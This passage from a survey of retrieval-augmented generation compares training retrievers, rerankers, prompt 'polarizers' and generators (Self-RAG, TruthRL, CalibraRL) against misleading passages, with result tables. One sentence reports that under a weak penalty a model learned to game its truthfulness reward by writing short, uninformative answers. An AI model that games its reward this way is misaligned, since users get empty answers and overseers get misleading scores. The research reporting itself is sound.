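| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| ASQA | 74.1 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

Giving GPT-4o twenty passages made it slightly worse on two of the three tests, and the reranker more than made up the loss. But the reranker both removes and reorders passages. Without a test of the retriever's own top 12 or so, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the choice of which passages to remove.

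Wu and colleagues kept the generator frozen. Their method, RRPO (ReRanking Preference Optimization), starts with 100 passages from a keyword search. The reranker samples them one at a time, and the generator answers again after each addition. Suppose the generator gives the right time for the fastest mile after reading the running passage, but answers "32 seconds" after the car passage is added. The reward falls from 3 to −1, which points to the car passage much more clearly than a single reward for the whole list would. RRPO needs one generator call for each passage in each sampled list, plus the calls for a baseline, the reward earned by the original reranker's top passages.

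With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator and the best of four rerankers, RRPO raised F1 from 41.2 to 43.2 on HotpotQA and from 48.6 to 49.7 on AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions with less ambiguous wording. Adding the same reranker to keyword search, before any training, had already raised F1 by 5.8 and 16.4 points. Another reranker, from the Qwen3 family, lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 35.4 to 25.7, and training raised it only to 27.7. So the choice of reranker mattered more than the training. The trained reranker also helped several generators that weren't used in its training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

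*R4* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a component to place each passage at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, because language models tend to overlook what is in the middle. Its reward is the similarity between a passage's embedding and the average embedding of the group it joins. So although R4 has "reinforced" in its name, its reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. R4 can move a misleading passage to a less prominent place, but it never removes one.

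Corrective RAG, another method from 2024, trains a filter without reinforcement learning. A small language model learns from labelled examples to score how relevant each retrieved document is to the question. If at least one score is high, the system cuts the documents into short strips and keeps the relevant ones. If every score is low, it discards the documents and searches the web. In unclear cases, it combines the relevant strips with web results. Training this filter takes no generator calls, and a new generator doesn't require a new filter. But its labels only mark relevance, so it should catch the page on car racing more easily than the *One Piece* passage, which is about the right series on the right channel but gives the wrong date.

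### LODESTAR

Hsu, Ko and colleagues started from a rule that generates one answer from each of ten passages and keeps the answer with the lowest entropy. This rule picks misleading passages slightly more often than chance. LODESTAR trains only a short text, called a polarizer, and inserts the same one between every passage and the question. The polarizer is meant to make the generator less certain when the passage is misleading and to leave its certainty unchanged when the passage supports the answer.

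In one example, the generator was almost certain of a wrong answer when given a misleading passage and of the right answer when given a supporting one. The polarizer raised the generator's entropy from 0.0013 to 0.0121 on the misleading passage and from 0.0021 to 0.0039 on the supporting one, so the lowest-entropy rule then chose the right answer.

The reward measures this change directly. For question $q$ and polarizer $\psi$, let $\Delta_q(\psi)$ be the generator's average entropy on the misleading passages minus its average on the supporting ones, and let $\Delta_q$ be the same difference without a polarizer. The reward is the average improvement over a batch of questions:

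$$S(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\Delta_q(\psi)-\Delta_q\big]$$

In the example, the difference improves by 0.0090, from −0.0008 to 0.0082. The reward depends on the passage labels from the two judge models and the exact-match test, not on grading the generator's answers during training. The system doesn't need labels once it is trained.

A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote the candidate polarizers, 128 at each of 300 steps, and GRPO made the better ones more likely. A run used 1,939 questions and took about seven hours on four GPUs. The winning text warns that the passage may be about something that only resembles the subject of the question, and that the information might be outdated, fictional or attributed to the wrong source. The prompt presents this warning to the generator as an expert's analysis of the passage, even when the passage is good. The warning works because it lowers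 the generator's confidence more on passages that lead to a wrong answer. Entropy rose by an average of 0.258 nats on those passages, and by only 0.007 on passages that led to a right answer.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the results were:

| Test | Misleading, random pick (%) | Misleading, lowest entropy (%) | Misleading, LODESTAR (%) | F1, lowest entropy | F1, LODESTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
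| Natural Questions | 33.4 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 0.4643 | 0.4789 |
| SQuAD | 27.2 | 24.7 | 21.4 | 0.5657 | 0.5968 |
| TriviaQA | 16.0 | 15.9 | 13.9 | 0.7129 | 0.7181 |
| EntityQuestions | 36.3 | 39.1 | 32.7 | 0.4610 | 0.4839 |
| WebQuestions | 31.4 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 0.3699 | 0.3917 |
| **Average** | 28.9 | 30.3 | 26.0 | 0.5148 | 0.5339 |

This is more direct evidence than for the other systems, because it includes a count of the misleading passages as well as grades for the answers. The result also looks reliable. Three training runs gave average F1 scores of 0.5283, 0.5343 and 0.5390, and each beat the lowest-entropy rule on all five tests. A GPT-4o judge accepted 64.4% of LODESTAR's answers and 61.3% of those chosen without the polarizer.

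The protection is still weak. More than a quarter of the chosen passages are misleading, only 2.9 percentage points fewer than with a random pick. Always choosing the best of the ten passages would have given an average F1 of 0.7288, and the polarizer closes about 9% of the gap between the lowest-entropy rule and that score. It also keeps one answer for every question, even if none of the ten passages supports the right answer, and it can't combine facts from two passages.

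Reinforcement learning contributed something that a hand-written warning didn't. A hand-written polarizer scored 0.5129, slightly below the score with no polarizer. Two automatic prompt-search methods that started from that text and used the same reward reached 0.5131 and 0.5160.

Hsu and colleagues also adapted three trained selectors to the same ten passages. For comparison, always taking the retriever's top passage gives an F1 of 0.4769:

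- GainRAG, a small reranker that learns from how much each passage helps the generator towards the correct answer, scored 0.4951.
- MBA-RAG, which learns from rewards but reads only the question, scored 0.4765. It can't tell one passage from another, so it learned to take the top one.
- CRITIC-R1, a critic that judges the answer drafted from each passage, scored 0.4626.

MBA-RAG and CRITIC-R1 were designed for other tasks, so their low scores don't mean much, but GainRAG's result is more informative. On four of the tests, choosing passages by its training signal, which uses the correct answer, gave an F1 of 0.6213, while the reranker trained to imitate that signal scored 0.4480. A signal that identifies helpful passages is therefore not enough. A small model also has to learn to recognise them without the answer, and 1,939 questions may be too few for that.

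### Compared with training the retriever

The main advantage of training the retriever or the query writer is better recall. A reranker can't recover evidence that the search missed, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and LODESTAR chooses from only ten passages. LeReT gained 9 to 29 points from better queries on questions that take several searches. A query writer can also reach passages outside the pool of 30 that HARR's retriever samples from during training.

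A trained retriever answers as quickly as an untrained one, while most of the other components add work to every question:

| Component | Can it find new passages? | Extra work per question | Effect of a new generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained retriever (HARR, R3) | Yes | None | R3 kept some of its gains on question answering and did harm on fact-checking |
| Query writer (LeReT) | Yes | A model call and a search for each round | No retraining, because the reward doesn't use the generator |
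| Search agent (s3) | Yes | Several calls to a 7B model, and more searches | Similar gains with three generators |
| Reranker (RRPO, DynamicRAG) | No | A score for every candidate, or one long call | RRPO helped several other generators |
| Polarizer (LODESTAR) | No | One generator run per candidate | Mixed |

Sun and colleagues found that DynamicRAG took 0.75 seconds to rerank 20 documents in one call and 0.61 seconds to answer. Answering from ten documents without a reranker took 0.57 seconds. Scoring the 20 documents one after another with a language model of the same size took 13 seconds.

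LODESTAR's ten runs take less compute than they might seem to, because each prompt contains a single passage and the generator needs to produce only one token before the software can calculate the entropy. The generator then finishes only the chosen answer. The more serious obstacle is that the entropy calculation requires token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer return. Changing the generator is also risky. Hsu and colleagues trained polarizers for three generators and tried every pairing of polarizer and generator, on Natural Questions and on the other four tests. A polarizer always helped the generator it was trained for, but four of the twelve results with a different generator showed a drop in F1, the largest being 0.019.

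The resources needed for training are harder to compare because they depend on the labels a team already has. HARR's runs take one to three hours on eight GPUs, similar to s3's two hours on five, and both need only questions with reference answers. LeReT also needs supporting articles, and LODESTAR needs two large judge models to label passages. Training the retriever also requires a decision about what to do with the index, which training the other components leaves unchanged.

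A team could combine several of these components, but their gains may overlap. Wu and colleagues tested their reranker together with Query2Doc, which uses a language model to expand the query. On HotpotQA, Query2Doc alone raised F1 by 6.4 points, the untrained reranker alone by 5.8, and the two together by only 6.6. These results don't support their claim that the components are "orthogonal". However, training the reranker by reinforcement learning added two points with or without Query2Doc.

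## Methods that change the language model itself

Choosing better passages can't fix every wrong answer. The generator may misread a good passage, as in the Nile example, or answer from a bad one when the collection holds nothing better. Training the generator can help in both cases, but this requires being able to change its weights.

### Self-RAG

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a language model to grade passages and its own sentences while it writes. The grades are special tokens, called reflection tokens, which they added to the model's vocabulary:

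| Token type | What it judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help at this point | Yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage has useful information for the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up what the model wrote | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is a useful response, whatever the passage contains | 1 to 5 |

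Training involves two models and no reinforcement learning:

1. GPT-4 labels between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of token.
2. A critic, which starts as a copy of Llama2-7B, learns to reproduce those labels. It agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types.
3. The critic works through 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Wherever it predicts that a search would help, the software inserts retrieved passages, and the critic adds the other tokens.
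4. The generator learns to predict the answers and the tokens as ordinary text. Training skips the inserted passages, so the generator doesn't learn to write them itself.

The finished system doesn't need the critic. The generator starts by predicting the retrieve token, and if "yes" gets more than a set share of the probability, usually 0.2, the retriever fetches passages. The generator then reads each passage separately and writes one candidate sentence from each. For a sentence $y$ written from passage $d$, the score is

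$$f(y,d)=p(y\mid q,d)+1.0\,s_{\text{relevance}}+1.0\,s_{\text{support}}+0.5\,s_{\text{usefulness}}$$

Each $s$ is the probability of the best value, such as "relevant", divided by the total probability of all values for that type of token. The system keeps the two best continuations after each sentence and returns the best complete answer.

In an invented example, the generator writes a runner's time from the running passage with a probability of 0.7. The grades are 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for support and 0.8 for usefulness, which counts half, so the total is 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.9. From the car passage, the generator writes "32 seconds" with a probability of 0.8 and grades of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, for a total of 2.2. The running passage scores higher because of its relevance and usefulness grades. The support grades are equal, since the car passage does support the 32-second answer.

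Self-RAG is better suited to catching unsupported answers, like the guess that Alexander Fleming went to Oxford, than misleading passages. None of its tokens measures whether a passage is true. The *One Piece* passage fully supports the wrong date, so all three grades could be high. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems that work as agents, criticizes self-reflection more broadly for relying on the model's own fallible judgments.

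Self-RAG needs trainable weights because its new tokens require new vocabulary entries, and the generator has to learn when to produce them. It also needs token probabilities every time it answers a question. Someone using a black-box API could prompt the model to grade passages in words, but that would be a different method, without the trained judgments.

### What Self-RAG gained

Asai and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the same instructions and answers without any tokens or passages. This separates the effect of Self-RAG's design from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and all three systems used retrieval at test time. PopQA asks about little-known people and things:

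| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 38.2 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Self-RAG on Llama2-7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the gain on every test. Self-RAG's passages and tokens added another 1.5 to 9.1 points.

In the same experiments, ChatGPT answered 70.1% of PubHealth's questions correctly without retrieval and 54.7% with it. Retrieval also lowered its TriviaQA score from 74.3% to 65.7%. Retrieved passages can therefore make a capable model much less accurate if it has neither been trained to handle them nor been given a good prompt.

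### Self-RAG and a trained retriever

Zhou and Chen compared Self-RAG with R3, which trains only the retriever. These are the percentages of correct answers in their ten-passage comparison:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original retriever | 42.1 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama3-8B, R3 | 48.2 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| Self-RAG on Llama3-8B, original retriever | 38.0 | 57.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
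| Self-RAG on Llama3-8B, other researchers' run | – | 56.4 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| Self-RAG on Llama2-7B | – | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG on Mistral-7B, other researchers' run | – | 64.8 | 72.4 | 74.9 |

On Natural Questions, R3 scores 10.2 points higher than Self-RAG with the same base model, and Self-RAG does worse than the system with no training at all. This gap may overstate the trained retriever's advantage, because Zhou and Chen ran this version of Self-RAG themselves, as a competitor to their own method. Their version also did much worse than the original on the other tests, even though Llama3 is newer and generally stronger than Llama2. Either Self-RAG's method doesn't suit Llama3 or the reproductions missed something important.

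On PubHealth, the original Self-RAG beats R3 by 3.1 points despite its older base model. This comparison isn't well controlled either, because Asai and colleagues used a different retriever and normally gave the model five passages, plus five more from a web search for questions like TriviaQA's.

R3 also had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because Zhou and Chen trained a separate retriever for each test, while Asai and colleagues trained one model for all of them. With so many differences, we can't tell from the table which approach is better. The results do suggest that Self-RAG is hard to reproduce, which matters to anyone planning to use it on a newer model.

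### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tried a simpler method, fine-tuning the generator on questions with distracting passages. They used only 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with the correct answer and five passages. In half of the examples, one passage contained the answer and the other four were the most distracting they could find or generate. In the other half, all five were distractors.

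They compared this with fine-tuning on the top five passages from ordinary retrieval, with and without a reranker. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on other questions from Natural Questions:

| Fine-tuning passages | A passage holds the answer | No passage holds the answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 | 12.8 | 40.3 |
| Top five retrieved | 62.4 | 21.0 | 46.9 |
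| Top five after reranking | 63.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 |

Fine-tuning on hard distractors raised overall accuracy by 9.1 points, while fine-tuning on ordinary passages raised it by 6.7. Compared with the reranked passages, the distractors raised accuracy by 12.1 points when no passage contained the answer but lowered it by 3.4 points when one did.

So which version is better depends on how often retrieval fails. Judging from the overall scores, retrieval found no passage with the answer for about 37% of the test questions. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, fine-tuning with hard distractors would stop being worthwhile once that share fell below about 22%. A better retriever could therefore make this fine-tuning unnecessary.

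The benefit mostly carried over to questions from other sources. Training on hard distractors beat training on reranked passages by 2.6 points on TriviaQA and 2.4 on WebQuestions, and the two methods scored about the same on PopQA.

When all five passages in a training example are distractors, nothing in the prompt supports the right answer, so the generator learns to ignore the passages and answer from memory. This is useful when it knows the answer, but may also encourage it to guess when it doesn't. These scores can't show this risk, because Amiraz and colleagues counted only right answers and did not distinguish false answers from abstentions.

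### Rewarding the generator for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the generator by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This training changes the probabilities of the words the generator writes. The same reward can instead be used to teach a retriever to prefer a useless passage to a damaging one.

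TruthRL uses GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Abstentions score above average and become more likely when all the other answers in the group are wrong, and score below average and become less likely when all the others are right. A two-valued reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer, does not make abstentions more likely in the first case.

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. With retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-8B gave these percentages on average:

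| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Fine-tuning on right answers made the model stop abstaining and give more wrong answers, which is a reason to worry about the fine-tuning on distractors. The two-valued reward gave the most right answers but also made the model stop abstaining. Compared with the two-valued reward, TruthRL avoided almost four wrong answers for each right answer it lost.

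On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL's model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered wrong answers on CRAG from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also lowered right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer. The generator answers without reading any documents. A second model then compares the answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

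Full credit for abstaining amounts to an unlimited penalty for wrong answers, so this reward alone would let the generator abstain on everything. A second term prevents this by penalising changes from the original model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(q,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The easiest way to score well on both terms is to keep answers that were already right and replace the wrong ones with abstentions. With Qwen3-8B, wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model hadn't forgotten the facts.

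This reward gives a false claim the maximum score if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it. The results don't show whether the model would resist a misleading passage, because its prompt contained no passages.

### Confidence and later rewards

TruthRL gives every wrong answer the same penalty and every abstention the same reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, varied both. If $c$ is the average probability of the tokens in the answer and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for answering is

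$$r=2z-1-0.5\,(c-z)^2$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 earns −1.45, and one with a confidence of 0.4 earns −1.08. The larger penalty for confident errors targets a problem that Hsu and colleagues found, in which the generator was almost certain of a false answer when given misleading passages.

The reward for abstaining depends on the other answers to the same question. Let $C$ be the number of right answers in the group and $W$ the number of wrong ones. CalibraRL estimates the chance $u$ that the generator's accuracy on this question is below 50%, and uses it to set the reward:

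$$u=P\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+C,\,1+W)<0.5\big),\qquad r_{\text{abstain}}=0.5\,(2u-1)$$

When one of six answers is right, $u$ is 0.94 and abstaining gets a reward of +0.44. When five are right, the reward is −0.44. The generator therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong.

Every method in the experiments received the same five passages for each question. With Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, the percentages were:

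| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

CalibraRL gave 7.3 points fewer wrong answers than TruthRL, but it also gave 7.2 points fewer right ones. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The result was better with Qwen2.5-7B, where wrong answers fell from 22.9% to 19.2% and right answers rose from 38.3% to 40.0%, averaged over three datasets.

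*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to search agents, with an abstention reward that depends on how well the model can answer each question. Among the questions the model chose to answer, the share it got right rose by up to 10.3 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Which one to train?

Whether to train the retriever or the generator often depends on access to the generator. A team can train its own retriever using only the text that an API returns, but training the generator requires its weights or a fine-tuning service. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the option to train the generator is disappearing for many commercial models.

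When either the retriever or the language model could be trained, the retriever usually takes less compute, though not always much less. Zhang and colleagues, who built HARR, estimate that fine-tuning a language model often takes more than ten hours on similar hardware, compared with about three at most for their retriever. But Amiraz and colleagues needed only 800 training questions, and training a retriever also requires running the generator many times. The gap should widen with larger generators, because training a retriever never requires storing gradients for the generator. In use, neither a trained retriever nor a generator trained to abstain adds any steps, whereas Self-RAG does because it writes a candidate sentence for every passage.

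A trained generator keeps what it has learned when the documents or the retriever change. TruthRL's training on CRAG also reduced wrong answers on the three other datasets. CalibraRL transferred less evenly, and after training on TriviaQA its generator still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. But when a better base model comes out, the team has to repeat the training, and Self-RAG's reproductions show that the same method may not work as well. A trained retriever can be used with the new model immediately, although R3's losses on PubHealth show that it may make the answers worse.

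Changing the generator can also harm its other abilities. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training reduced the share the model solved from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the trained model abstained 91.3% of the time. TruthRL's model solved 84.6%, so this damage is avoidable.

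*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports an average score of 62.2 on ten tests of general ability after training, compared with 61.6 before. However, training stopped if any of those scores fell by more than 10%, which partly guaranteed this result. When the penalty for changing the model was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. Training with another reward, based on the share of claims that retrieved pages supported, lowered the score for open-ended chat from 54.7 to 42.2. Training a retriever can't cause this kind of harm, because it doesn't change the generator used for other tasks.

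### When every passage is bad

If the search missed a good passage in the collection, better retrieval can supply it but training the generator can't. The generator may still answer correctly from memory. If the collection holds no good passage, the retriever can only choose the least harmful one, which helps if the generator then abstains or answers correctly from memory.

When no passage holds the answer, fine-tuning on hard distractors teaches the generator to answer from memory, while TruthRL teaches it to abstain unless it is likely to be right. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in this case from 12.8% to 32.0%, which still left 68% of questions without a right answer. For a quiz app, more right answers may be worth some extra false ones, but for medical or legal questions TruthRL's approach is much safer.

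Self-RAG has no token for abstention. It ranks the candidate sentences against each other, so if all the passages are bad, it normally still returns the highest-ranked sentence. A designer can make it discard sentences that the model marks as unsupported, but a misleading passage can fully support a false answer.

### Do the gains add up?

Zhou and Chen's results with Llama3-Instruct give some idea of whether training both components helps. This model is Llama3-8B with further training to follow instructions, and R3's retriever learned from the original Llama3-8B. With ten passages, the percentages of correct answers were:

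| Test | Llama3-8B, original retriever | Llama3-8B, R3 | Llama3-Instruct, original retriever | Llama3-Instruct, R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.1 | 48.2 | 52.7 or 54.7 | 56.5 |
| TriviaQA | 62.5 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| PubHealth | 64.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 66.1 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 59.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

(The paper gives two values for Llama3-Instruct with the original retriever on Natural Questions.)

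On all four tests, switching to the instruction-tuned generator helped more than training the retriever. Zhou and Chen write that tuning a small retriever can bring improvements "on par with tuning a LLM". This is roughly true for question answering with one passage, where R3 with Llama3-8B scored 65.8% on TriviaQA and Llama3-Instruct with the original retriever scored 65.2%. It is not true with ten passages, because Llama3-Instruct made much better use of the extra text.

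Adding R3 to the better generator still gained 1.8 or 3.8 points on Natural Questions, but it gained almost nothing on TriviaQA and lost 5.7 points on PubHealth. This is a harsh test because the retriever never received feedback from that generator. HARR is a fairer test because it trained its retriever with Search-R1, a model already tuned by reinforcement learning, but the average gain was only about half a point of F1. Retriever training may still help after generator training, but the evidence is weak.

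Training the retriever and the generator together creates another difficulty. When a single reward updates both, as in the joint version of Li and colleagues' translation system, the retriever learns which documents help the current generator, but the best choice of documents can change as the generator does.

This suggests training the generator first and the retriever second. Another reason for this order is that a reward of +1, 0 or −1 can separate useless passages from damaging ones only if the generator sometimes abstains, and TruthRL makes abstention much more common. A generator trained only for accuracy almost never abstains, so the reward would lose this distinction. Neither HARR nor R3 trained a retriever with a generator that had first learned to abstain.
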